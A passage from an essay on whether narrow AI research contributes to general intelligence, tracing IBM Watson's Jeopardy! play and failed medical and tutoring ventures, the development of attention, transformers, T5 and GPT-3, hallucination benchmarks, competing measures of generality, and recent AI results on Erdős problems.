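A person would instead see that this clue fits cities all over the world and that the category must be there to narrow them down. The New Atlantis (2011) added that anyone who knows enough about Toronto to know about its airports also knows that it isn't in the United States. The magazine attributed the error to a lack of words in the clue that point strongly to Chicago, so searching for the clue's words would not bring up the city.

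Watson's confidence estimate, however, worked well. According to a writer who followed the project, quoted by Mind Matters (2019), Watson had 14% confidence in its wrong answer, Toronto, and 11% in the correct one, Chicago. At that level it would not have buzzed on an ordinary clue, but every contestant must answer the final one. Watson had also bet only $947. The mistake is good evidence that Watson could not work out what the category was for, but it does little to show that Watson was unreliable in general.

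Two other errors are harder to interpret. On a clue about the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won gold in 1904, Watson said "leg". The judges rejected this because the oddity was that he was missing a leg. Another clue required the name of a Paris museum, and Watson said "Picasso", ranking the correct answer, "Modern Art", third. Darwinian Conservatism's *Watson's Mistakes* (2015) points out that Jennings and Rutter didn't get either clue right. Jennings had guessed that the gymnast had only one hand, which is at least a possible oddity, whereas having a leg is not. The wrong answers may therefore differ in kind even though they scored the same.

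### Verdicts on Watson

Kurzweil welcomed Watson as a sign that computers were mastering language, including the puns and metaphors common in *Jeopardy!* clues. No earlier system had come close to champions at handling this wordplay. But Watson could often find the answer to a playful clue from the factual words in it, so its correct answers don't show how much of the wordplay it could interpret.

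Goertzel expected some of Watson's technologies to be useful for AGI, but thought its architecture was the wrong basis for a general intelligence. The design supports his view, because every part of DeepQA helped pick one short answer from a list. The system had no way to set itself a goal, try something out, or learn a new task from experience. A general system might use DeepQA to look things up, but would have to get those abilities elsewhere.

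Searle's article on Watson, which Warthen quotes, was headlined "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on ‘Jeopardy!’". The pardon clue shows why he thought Watson's symbols meant nothing to it. DeepQA could place Nixon correctly in the logical form without any information about what a pardon is or why someone might want one. In Searle's view, adding that information would only have added symbols.

Jennings was less sure of the difference between Watson and a human player. After the match he wrote that Watson's techniques "sounded just like mine", since he too picked out key words, searched his memory for associations and checked the best ones against the context. People are not always good at observing how they think, so this is weak evidence about what his brain was doing. *Watson's Mistakes* uses the comparison to argue against Searle, with a thought experiment in which Jennings had been a robot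 all along. If his play would not then be evidence of thought, it is hard to see how anyone's behaviour could be. Searle could answer that we have other reasons to believe that people think, above all that they have brains like our own.

In May 2013, participants in an online forum debated whether Watson was really narrow. One said it was already useful in several occupations and that the list kept growing. He or she asked whether Watson would still be narrow if it did most things better than people. Another replied that Watson couldn't plan a solution to a new kind of problem, or even play a simple board game, unless a person wrote a new module for it. The second participant still thought Watson was much less narrow than Deep Blue and could be a substantial part of a general system.

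Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the risks of AI, argued that if Watson came to surpass people in many fields, the advances involved would almost inevitably help somebody build more general and more dangerous systems, even if Watson itself remained harmless. Dai was applying an argument from *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* (Wei Dai, 2012) that progress in AI can do harm simply by leaving people less time to learn how to give a superintelligence human values.

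Dai distinguished what a system can become from what its methods can contribute, which the rest of the forum debate tended to mix up. But it is hard to say how far the point extends. When a reader of the earlier post asked whether self-driving cars or speech recognition would count as worrying progress, Dai agreed that there was no natural place to draw the line and that the argument could even cover computer hardware. If almost any advance in computing helps, saying that Watson helped doesn't tell us much about Watson. Dai's claim was also conditional on Watson surpassing people in many fields, which it never did.

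### Watson in medicine

The day after the final broadcast, IBM planned to announce a project with Columbia University and the University of Maryland to build an assistant that physicians could question. Markoff reported that the assistant might be available in as little as 18 months. Medicine seemed a natural choice because doctors have far more to read than they have time for.

As Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) explain in *WatsonPaths*, the core of Watson matched passages of text to a factoid question, but some important applications involve other kinds of question. This is often true in medicine. A textbook may state which drug treats a particular infection, but no passage states what to do for a patient with three illnesses, an allergy and an inconclusive scan. *WatsonPaths* was an attempt to deal with such whole scenarios by drawing inferences from several pieces of text.

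IBM's most prominent medical product, Watson for Oncology, recommended cancer treatments. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the medical news service STAT, found that the product worked very differently from the quiz show system. About two dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, decided which treatment the software should recommend for patients with given characteristics. The software searched the medical literature only for material to support the recommendation.

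The growing list of occupations in the forum debate was therefore misleading. "Watson" had become the name of a family of products, and people did much of the work of adapting each one. After nearly six years, Watson for Oncology covered seven types of cancer. When a conference presentation changed the treatment guidelines for advanced lung cancer within a week, the doctors had to add the new literature and cases to the system themselves, whereas a good oncologist could have read the new guideline and applied it the next morning. The hospital's lead trainer, Mark Kris, admitted that updating Watson had "been a struggle".

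Some of the difficulties were clearly technical. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas tried to build its own adviser with Watson, and gave up after spending more than three years and about $60 million. Lynda Chin, who led the project, said that teaching a machine to read a patient's record was "a lot harder than anyone thought", because records are full of abbreviations, errors and different writing styles. Strickland (2019), in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, reports the same trouble in many other attempts to apply Watson. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told her that AI systems of the time couldn't understand ambiguity in medical documents or pick up the subtle clues a doctor would notice.

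Chin described another obstacle, a shortage of patient data. To find out which patients respond to which treatments, a system would need data on a great many of them, and even 10,000 people with lung cancer would be too few once they were divided into smaller groups. No institution had enough data, and a system much more capable than Watson would have needed it too.

Watson also had commercial problems. IBM sold Watson for Oncology around the world without publishing a scientific paper on how it affected doctors or patients. The investigation found that paying customers or IBM staff had been involved in all but one of the existing studies. IBM was under pressure after reporting 21 consecutive quarters of falling revenue. It had also spent about $4 billion on health data companies and then, according to Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health’s stumble and possible fall*, didn't know how to use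 them. At MD Anderson, there were internal allegations of overspending and mismanagement, and an audit found violations of purchasing rules. Poor management could have made even a better product fail, so the money IBM and its customers lost is not a good measure of what the technology could do.

The studies that did exist mostly measured how often the system agreed with doctors. It agreed as often as 96% of the time for some cancers in some countries, but only about 33% of the time at a hospital in Denmark, which decided not to buy it. These rates don't prove that the software was wrong in Denmark or useful where agreement was high, because doctors in different countries treat the same cancer differently and the system reproduced the preferences of one hospital. IBM replied that the product saved doctors time and was improving rapidly, and many doctors in India and Southeast Asia agreed that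 it saved time.

### Watson as a tutor

IBM also tried to turn Watson into a tutor for schoolchildren and students. *A Cautionary AI tale* (Toppo, 2024) describes how Satya Nitta, an IBM researcher, obtained more than $100 million and 130 technologists for the project, which had essentially ended by 2017.

One reason was that many pupils didn't want to talk to the software, which asked them to write answers in their own words. Some just typed "IDK" ("I don't know"), and others wrote less and less. The software had little or no measurable effect on learning. Nitta concluded that a tutor's main task is to keep pupils engaged, and that AI is badly suited to this. His conclusion is about motivation rather than narrowness, so even a machine that could answer any question might fail to keep pupils engaged.

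Kristen DiCerbo saw a different weakness while working on the project for the publisher Pearson, IBM's partner. About 20 of her colleagues trained Watson on thousands of students' answers to textbook questions. It did well at first, but when a student asked something unexpected, it gave no answer or a nonsensical one. After more than a year, she was still hoping the next version would be better.

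DiCerbo's account illustrates brittleness, and it is more relevant to the dispute about narrow AI than the $100 million. Watson could handle unexpected subjects on a quiz show, where each clue arrives complete and needs one reply, but it could not handle unexpected turns in a conversation. In a lesson, the meaning of a question depends on what the student has just said and what they have misunderstood, and nobody can list these possibilities in advance.

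### Ferrucci on prediction and understanding

After the "Toronto" answer, Ferrucci told Markoff, "We failed to deeply understand what was going on there". He later explained more fully what he meant by understanding in an interview with Lex Fridman, *David Ferrucci*. He said that one form of intelligence is the ability to predict, including predicting the answer to a question. A system that learns to do this accurately from past data is intelligent in a way and may be extremely useful. But if it can't explain how it reaches its answers, people will regard it as a savant or an "alien intelligence". To count as understanding something in the way people do, it also has to give reasons that others can follow, check and use for themselves.

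Watson had made only a small start on explaining its answers. Its developers could display an evidence profile to explain why one answer had outscored another. For example, a profile showed that Argentina had more support than Bolivia from geography and from reliable sources. But the medical and teaching projects needed arguments that a doctor could question or a student could learn from, and a list of scores did not provide them.

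Ferrucci's idea of understanding is easier to test than Searle's, because it concerns what a system can communicate rather than whether it has a mind. But, as he recognised, an explanation can convince people and still be wrong, and it may have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Listeners who reason well can catch some of these failures, but he said that if the listeners reason badly, everyone will do badly together.

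David Ferrucci, who led the Watson team, founded a company called Elemental Cognition in 2015 to work on machines that understand language. In his opinion, researchers already knew how to build AGI and just needed to prove it. He told Martin Ford, who interviewed him for a book about AI, that they were not waiting for "some enormous breakthrough".

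## What language models took from narrow research

The language models that now answer almost any question take their basic design from research on machine translation, not from Watson. In 1965, Dreyfus had treated machine translation as a typical case of AI research making no progress. The history of these models is therefore a good test of the claim that narrow research yields no methods, components or lessons that a more general system could use.

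### Attention and the transformer

By 2014 researchers could train a neural network to translate in two stages. An encoder turned an English sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder used the list to produce a French sentence one word at a time. The list had the same length whether the English sentence had five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this fixed length was why such networks did badly on long sentences.

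Their solution was to keep a separate list for every English word, and to let the decoder draw on all of them each time it chose a French word. A small additional network gave each English word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the decoder received the weighted average:

context for the next French word = (w₁ × h₁) + (w₂ × h₂) + … + (wₙ × hₙ)

Here h₁ is the list for the first English word, which also reflects the words around it, and w₁ is that word's weight. The network calculates new weights for each French word. Researchers call this technique attention. To translate "the man", for example, the network has to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" based on the noun. The network put weight on both "the" and "man" and correctly produced "l'homme", although nobody had given it a rule about French articles.

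Attention raised the network's score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, a measure of how closely translations match human ones, and the score no longer fell on long sentences. An older system that translated phrase by phrase still scored higher, at 33.3. But the network's vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language, and on sentences without unknown words, a version trained for longer scored slightly higher than the older system.

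These networks still read a sentence in order, and each step had to wait for the one before, which made training slow. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the step-by-step reading and relied on attention alone. In their design, the transformer, every word has three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares a word's query with the keys of the other words, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols:

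attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. Dividing by √d keeps the comparisons from growing so large that the network stops learning. The network repeats this operation in several layers. In one published example, much of the attention for the word "making" went to "more difficult", which came several words later and completed the phrase "making ... more difficult".

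The transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. Translation was the main purpose of both inventions and supplied nearly all the evidence for them, but the 2017 work also had wider aims. Vaswani and colleagues tried the transformer on analysing English grammar, where it did almost as well as the best specialised programs, and they planned to extend it to images, audio and video. The general method therefore did not come entirely from an interest in translation. But the networks they trained were still narrow by Goertzel's test, because switching from translation to grammar meant training a new one.

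### Question answering datasets as a measure of progress

Researchers also needed a way to tell whether a new design was an improvement. For reading, the best-known measure was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it from more than 100,000 questions that paid online workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of text from the accompanying passage. For example, a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla mentions a "16,000 rpm bladeless turbine", and one question is how fast the turbine ran.

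The usual score, F1, gives credit for partly correct answers. If a program answers "16,000 rpm bladeless turbine", it has found both words of the correct answer, but half of the words it gave are wrong. F1 combines the two proportions, 100% and 50%, into a score of 67%.

Rajpurkar and colleagues' first program scored 51.0% on SQuAD, against 86.8% for people. Within months the best published model had reached 77.8%, according to *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a harder dataset for that reason. It also reported two other estimates of the human score, 90.5% and 80.7%, measured in different ways. So SQuAD could show clearly that programs were improving, but not exactly when they had caught up with people.

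Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022), in *QA Dataset Explosion*, counted more than 80 new datasets for question answering and reading comprehension in two years. They attribute the boom partly to neural networks' need for large amounts of data, and say that research groups hardly coordinated with one another. Many of the datasets contained repetitive patterns that programs could exploit. Rogers and colleagues still credit these datasets with "undeniable progress", and think that researchers now better understand the danger of such patterns.

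### Ten tasks in one network

McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), at the software company Salesforce, tried to use question answering to get beyond single tasks. Their paper, *The Natural Language Decathlon*, turned ten tasks into questions about a piece of text. Translation became "What is the translation from English to German?", and other tasks covered summaries, film reviews, restaurant bookings and the pronouns of Winograd schemas. A single network with attention learned all ten tasks from about 1.9 million examples. The team compared it with ten copies of the same network, each trained on one task.

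The single network did worse than the separate networks on eight of the ten tasks. It scored 70.8 rather than 75.5 on SQuAD, 62.0 rather than 72.6 on turning questions into database commands, and 16.1 rather than 25.5 on translation. On summaries the difference was only 0.1. McCann and colleagues call the results comparable, which is fair for the total. Their best single network, which learned SQuAD before the other tasks, scored 572 out of 1,000 in total, against 586 for the ten separate networks. But on translation it got only slightly more than half the score of the separate translation network.

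One of the two improvements was on a task that tested whether a network could find kinds of facts in a text that it had not been trained to find. For instance, a network that had learned to find a book's illustrator might be asked to find something else. Joint training raised the score from 15.6 to 28.0, the largest gain on any of the ten tasks. This was also the only task designed to test transfer.

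The single network also handled some other small changes. After learning to classify film reviews as positive or negative, it did the same for Amazon and Yelp reviews with over 80% accuracy and no further training. It did almost as well when the possible answers were "happy" and "angry" instead of "positive" and "negative". Combining narrow tasks had produced a system that was worse at most of them but better at adapting, which benchmark scores alone would not have shown.

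Gardner and colleagues drew on this experiment when they argued that question answering is only a format. They thought it would probably be better for tasks to share one representation of language but have separate output components. Research soon moved toward models in which tasks shared the output component too.

### Broad pretraining

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues at Google (2019) made the format even simpler in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, by treating every task as taking in text and producing text. For example, given "translate English to German: That is good.", their model T5 had to produce "Das ist gut." T5 was a transformer with an encoder and a decoder, much like the 2017 original.

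T5 differed from the Salesforce network mainly in its pretraining. Before learning any particular task, it processed text from a collection of about 750 gigabytes of English web pages. A program removed short stretches of this text, and the model learned to fill the gaps. Nobody had to label the text, because the missing words were the right answers.

Raffel and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training the same fairly small model in several ways, each for the same number of steps. In the table, SuperGLUE is a collection of language tasks meant to be hard for programs, and the SQuAD score counts only exact matches.

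| Training | SQuAD | SuperGLUE | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then each task separately | 80.9 | 71.4 | 27.0 |
| Web text and all tasks mixed together | 79.8 | 67.3 | 25.2 |
| All tasks without web text, then each task separately | 77.4 | 65.4 | 26.8 |

In the second row, mixing the tasks still did some harm, though less than in 2018. The third row is more relevant to the dispute about narrow research. A model trained only on labelled tasks, including the one it was about to be tested on, did clearly worse at reading than a model first trained to fill gaps in web pages. The exception was translation, where training on labelled tasks worked almost as well for German and slightly better for French and Romanian, perhaps because the web text was all in English.

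The largest T5 had 11 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. It trained on about a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and achieved the best results so far on 18 of 24 measures. On SQuAD it reached an F1 score of 96.2%, five points above the estimated human score at the time, and Raffel and colleagues doubted that further gains on SQuAD would be meaningful. But T5 set no records in translation, the task the transformer was invented for, where the best systems still used techniques specific to translation.

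T5 also had to learn each task separately to get its best results. In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) trained T5 further to try to make one model for all question answering. They used eight datasets with four kinds of answer: a stretch of the passage, an answer in the model's own words, a choice from several options, and yes or no. On average, this model did better than separate T5 models trained for the individual datasets.

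Khashabi and colleagues thought earlier attempts had failed because they mixed tasks that were too different. Questions about reading have more in common with each other than with translation, even if the answers take different forms. Their model averaged 60.7 on 12 datasets it had not trained on, while the best version trained on a single kind of answer averaged 45.8. The multiple-choice questions it trained on all had four options, but it also did well on questions with five or eight.

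This transfer had a sharp limit. When Khashabi and colleagues trained the model without its only dataset of yes-or-no questions, its score on that dataset fell from 90.2 to 8.3. Guessing "yes" or "no" would have been right about half the time, so the model must usually have answered with something else. People don't need thousands of examples to learn that "Was America the first country to have a president?" calls for a yes or a no.

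### GPT-3 and trivia

GPT-3 needed no such training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) gave it 175 billion parameters, about sixteen times as many as T5, and trained it only to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of text, mostly from web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia. They then tested it on TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, without further adjusting its parameters.

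GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions correctly when given only an instruction. Adding one example question and answer raised this to 68.0%, and a few dozen raised it to 71.2%. T5 had scored 50.1% after training on the dataset, or 60.5% with extra pretraining designed for question answering. A specialised system that searched 21 million documents for each answer had scored 68.0%, whereas GPT-3 had no documents to search.

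The specialised system, which searched documents, still outscored GPT-3 on the other two datasets. It scored 44.5% to GPT-3's 29.9% on real Google search queries, and 45.5% to 41.5% on a third set of questions.

The trivia result is also in some doubt, because the web pages in GPT-3's training text may have included the test questions. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps, but a bug in their program left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They found that the overlaps had little effect on most of their results, but *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) raises the possibility that GPT-3 had seen most of TriviaQA's test questions together with the answers.

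Memorised answers would make 71.2% a poor measure of how much GPT-3 could work out for itself, but they would not easily explain why examples helped. On the third set of questions, the score rose from 14.4% with only an instruction to 41.5% with a few dozen examples. GPT-3's parameters were the same both times, so any memorised answers were already there without the examples. The examples probably showed GPT-3 what sort of answer to give. UnifiedQA had needed a training set to make this kind of adjustment, and Watson had needed weeks of work by engineers.

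### What changed between 2018 and 2020

The Salesforce team and the GPT-3 team both wanted one model that could do many tasks described to it in words. GPT-3 was more successful partly because of its greater scale. T5's SuperGLUE score rose from 63.3 with 60 million parameters to 88.9 with 11 billion, and GPT-3's trivia score rose smoothly over eight versions of increasing size.

In the comparison of training methods, broad pretraining clearly improved reading even though all the models were the same size, so scale was not the only cause. One plausible explanation is that a network which learns ten tasks from scratch must also learn English from the same examples, so the tasks compete for its parameters. A network that has already processed a lot of English has less to learn for each task.

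Careful engineering on benchmarks also contributed. Raffel and colleagues compared a T5 model with one that had the same size and amount of pretraining but lacked their improvements. T5 scored 85.4 on SQuAD, and the other model scored 83.0.

### What carried over and what did not

| Product of narrow research | Original purpose | Use in later language models |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and the transformer | Translation | Basic design of T5 and GPT-3 |
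| SQuAD and similar datasets | Training and testing reading programs | Training material for T5 and UnifiedQA |
| Fixed tests and scores such as F1 | Comparing specialised systems | Choosing between designs, measuring progress |
| Document retrieval | Finding answers to factoid questions | Supplying facts that a model lacks |
| Watson's scoring programs | Weighing answers to quiz clues | None in GPT-3 |
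| Hand-made lists of answer types | Recognising what a clue asks for | None in GPT-3 |

What a narrow network learned was sometimes useful for other tasks. McCann and colleagues had earlier found that the internal representations of a translation network improved performance on question answering and on judging the tone of reviews. So translation contributed knowledge of language as well as a design, although web text later proved a much larger source of that knowledge.

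Retrieval is the technique that language models most clearly took from question answering research. The document-searching system that competed with GPT-3 found promising passages and then took an answer from them, as the TREC systems and Watson had, but it learned which documents to fetch instead of relying on rules. Retrieval also helped UnifiedQA. After training on a set of science questions, the model scored 78.5 without passages and 89.6 with relevant ones.

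Later researchers did not reuse Watson's hand-written scorers, and GPT-3 has no corresponding parts. If GPT-3 answers a "where" question with a place, it learned to do so from text. Voss's idea of external intelligence fits this part of the history well, since later researchers abandoned the parts that contained the most human knowledge about one kind of question. Methods of learning and measuring were easier to reuse.

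This history shows that narrow research can contribute to more general systems, but not that it usually contributes much. People remember attention because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the methods from the same years that no later system used. Ferrucci's team had found that most published techniques didn't improve Watson, which suggests that there were many such methods.

### Whether predicting text was narrow research

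A critic could accept this history and still argue that the decisive step was learning to predict text of every kind, which was not narrow research. Much of this is true. T5 did worse when it was trained on labelled tasks alone, without web text, and Brown and colleagues explicitly wanted models that could switch between tasks with people's "fluidity and generality". By 2020 the people doing this work were no longer trying to build better systems for single tasks such as translation or quizzes.

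But predicting the next word was already how translation networks learned. The decoder that Bahdanau and colleagues trained in 2014 gave each possible translation a probability, which it worked out one word at a time:

p(translation) = p(word 1, given the source) × p(word 2, given word 1 and the source) × …

Without the source sentence, the same formula describes a language model such as GPT-3. Language modelling had also long been a specialised task with its own benchmarks, and GPT-3 was tested on one of them. T5's method, filling gaps in text, also came from earlier narrow work. Rogers and colleagues point out that it is essentially the cloze test, a reading exercise in which one supplies a missing word, and that several question answering datasets had used this form.

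The training task was old and fairly narrow. The new step was to apply it to an enormous variety of text and use the resulting model as a basis for other tasks. Narrow research alone did not lead to that step, but it was useful to the researchers who took it. They relied on an architecture developed for translation and tested their progress on question answering.

It is harder to say whether language models needed narrow research. Someone working directly on general intelligence might have invented attention, and no experiment can settle that now. Still, translation made the need for attention easy to see. Bahdanau and colleagues could plot translation scores against sentence length, which a project that measured only general intelligence could not have done. The scores fell as sentences got longer, pointing to a specific fault in the design.

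### Declining to answer

Watson's ability to withhold answers when its confidence was low carried over less well to language models. IBM's engineers had a strong reason to develop this ability, because wrong answers on *Jeopardy!* cost money.

The original SQuAD did not reward programs for recognising unanswerable questions, because every question had an answer in the passage. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added more than 50,000 questions that looked answerable but could not be answered from the passage. To do well, a program had to recognise these questions and give no answer. A strong system that had scored 86% on the old version scored only 66% on the new one.

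UnifiedQA learned to decline from these questions alone. Without them in its training, its score on the new version of SQuAD fell from 89.6 to 47.3, while its score on the original version, where declining is never right, rose from 93.4 to 95.3. Training on them apparently made the model slightly too cautious.

For current language models, one of the best measures is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced in November 2025. It has about 6,000 questions, and a model may decline to answer any of them. The firm calls one of its results the hallucination rate:

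hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 24 wrongly and declines 16. Of the 40 questions it didn't get right, it answered 24 wrongly instead of declining, so its hallucination rate is 60%. This doesn't mean that 60% of its answers are wrong, because the rate leaves out the questions it got right. Lucky guesses count as right answers, so the rate slightly understates how often a model guesses.

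In late October 2026 the firm reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All four are capable general models, so being able to answer a wide range of questions evidently doesn't make a model consistently decline the ones it can't answer.

The habit also does not decline steadily from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without loss of accuracy, but two months later the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was somewhat higher.

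A low rate alone doesn't make a model good, however. The lowest in the Artificial Analysis results from September 2026 was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. The firm therefore also publishes an index that adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so it should answer only when p is above one half. On a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers, it should always guess, so a developer who wants high scores on such tests has little reason to teach a model to decline.

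Many language models can now search the web for information they lack, which Watson could not do during a game. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested how well five commercial models decide when to search. Half of the 400 questions were about common knowledge, and half were about news from two days in November 2025, too recent to be in the models' training data. Each question offered "not enough information" as an option.

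OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others, which is close to ideal. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it was right 38 of the 39 times it searched. It often chose "not enough information" when it could have looked up the answer. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models received somewhat different instructions, and all of them are older than the leading models of late 2026.

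Even the two best models seem to have relied partly on wording. More than half of the news questions contained an obvious clue to their date, such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored the models' decisions on these questions from −1 to 1, and both models' scores fell from about 0.84 to below 0.6 when there was no such clue.

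## Whether language models are narrow or general

People who think narrow AI cannot lead to general intelligence can respond to the success of language models by saying that these models are narrow too, just much broader than Watson. If so, the models' success is no evidence that narrow research can lead to general intelligence. But if the models are general, then a line of work that took its basic design from machine translation has produced general systems, and the critics need another argument. Whether the models are general depends partly on what they can do and partly on how one measures generality, and the main measures give conflicting results.

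### Three measures of generality

Legg and Hutter's 2007 formula is the most exact definition of general intelligence. It sums 2^(−K) × V over all computable environments, where V is the total reward a system can expect in an environment (at most 1) and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment.

The weights fall quickly as tasks take more bits to describe. Suppose a game in which one of two buttons always pays takes 20 bits to describe, and chess takes 1,000. A perfect result in the button game adds about a millionth to a system's score, while a perfect result at chess adds about 10⁻³⁰¹. A tiny program that could find out which button pays would therefore score higher than Deep Blue, which could not learn the button game.

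Nobody can calculate the exact score of a real system, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can work out K for all of them. K also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two systems.

The AI researcher François Chollet objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to judging systems by skill alone, since developers can buy almost any amount of skill with training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out some weights, the measure for a single task is:

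efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations the system must handle go beyond those it has practised on. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. One then averages the result over a range of tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 10 games and the other after 10,000, the first is more efficient.

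Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, took a more practical approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They use two axes, one for breadth and one for performance. On the breadth axis, a system is narrow if it has a clearly defined task or set of tasks. It is general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The performance axis starts at level 0, for things that are not AI at all, and has five levels above that:

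1. Emerging: as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
2. Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
3. Expert: at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults.
4. Virtuoso: at least as good as the top 1%.
5. Superhuman: better than everyone.

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so it can be superhuman at some tasks and still be rated only "emerging" overall. The table rates the same systems on each measure. The small game learner is hypothetical.

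| System | Legg and Hutter | Chollet | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Extremely low, because chess has so little weight | Close to zero, because programmers supplied the skill | Narrow, virtuoso |
| A small program that quickly learns any simple game | Far above Deep Blue | High, if the tasks are simple games | Narrow, at a low level |
| ChatGPT in 2023 | Unknown | Depends on what counts as experience | General, emerging |

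A language model's score on Chollet's measure depends heavily on whether pretraining is counted. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 4,000 years to read GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of training text. If all of that text counts as experience, GPT-3 learned very inefficiently. Counting it as prior knowledge doesn't improve the score, because the measure divides by prior knowledge as well as experience. GPT-3 looks efficient only if one ignores pretraining and counts just the few examples a user types in.

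Morris and colleagues had thus moved language models out of the "narrow" column in the same year that Goertzel argued they belonged in it.

### Goertzel's closed-scope account

In Goertzel's view, language models are narrow, but their range is still broader than any one person's mind, so they don't always look narrow to their users. The range covers some of the tasks that have examples on the Internet, and it is limited by what people knew and could do when the developers collected the text.

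Goertzel supports this by arguing from history that people keep extending the range of human tasks. The Internet now contains examples of many things that nobody had any idea how to do a hundred years ago, and in fifty years it will contain examples of things nobody can imagine today. A model trained on everything written before 1900 might write excellent letters and design a decent steam engine, but on this account it would not have invented radio astronomy.

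The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one model against all of humanity, and very few individuals have ever invented a new kind of task. Goertzel says that individual people also adapt far better than language models, but the historical argument doesn't establish that.

Goertzel also conceded that whether language models are general depends on the measure. He thought a language model with a somewhat better grasp of reality and suitable equipment might come "quite close" to human capability by Nilsson's employment test.

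This account led Goertzel to predict that no variation on the transformer would reach the human level, which he took to be that of PhD research, in complex reasoning with many steps. This seemed "very intuitively clear" to him, but he considered it an open question how close transformers could get.

The reason was that errors multiply. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and an argument has 50 steps, it will get the whole argument right only about 8% of the time. At the time this looked like a serious obstacle. The best systems scored at most 36% on a collection of university-level science problems, and ChatGPT confidently gave wrong answers to long multiplications.

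But the calculation assumes that the system never goes back to find its mistakes. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the same 50-step argument would be right 95% of the time, and checking is one way to reach that accuracy. Goertzel reported that GPT-4's score on a mathematics test rose from 54% to 84% when it wrote small programs to check its own answers, but he did not expect such methods to be enough for real work in science.

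### Testing the account on mathematics and ciphers

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every positive ε. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with more than n^(1+ε) such pairs for a particular ε. The number theorist Will Sawin soon showed that ε can be greater than 0.014.

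Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and calls it innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called it a milestone, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that was exciting in itself.

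MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* fits Goertzel's view better. It says that the model used ideas mathematicians had already explored and written about, and that its contribution was to suppose Erdős was wrong and keep applying known approaches until one produced a counterexample. But the same article says that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity. If people would judge the work that way, the model was doing PhD-level research, which is the standard Goertzel had set.

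The solution to another of Erdős's problems is harder to explain as persistence with known approaches. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 60 years, always starting from Erdős's framing in terms of probability. Physics World reports that a language model took a different approach, which led to a correct proof less than a page long.

This result also counts against Roitblat's prediction that current models could report insights people had already published but could not solve an insight problem with no known answer. Roitblat illustrates such problems with a metaphor from Kaplan and Simon, in which someone looking for a diamond in a dark room can grope along the floor or look for the light switch. Roitblat thought a model could not change from one strategy to the other unless people had designed both into it. Finding a new framing after 60 years looks very much like such a change of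 strategy.

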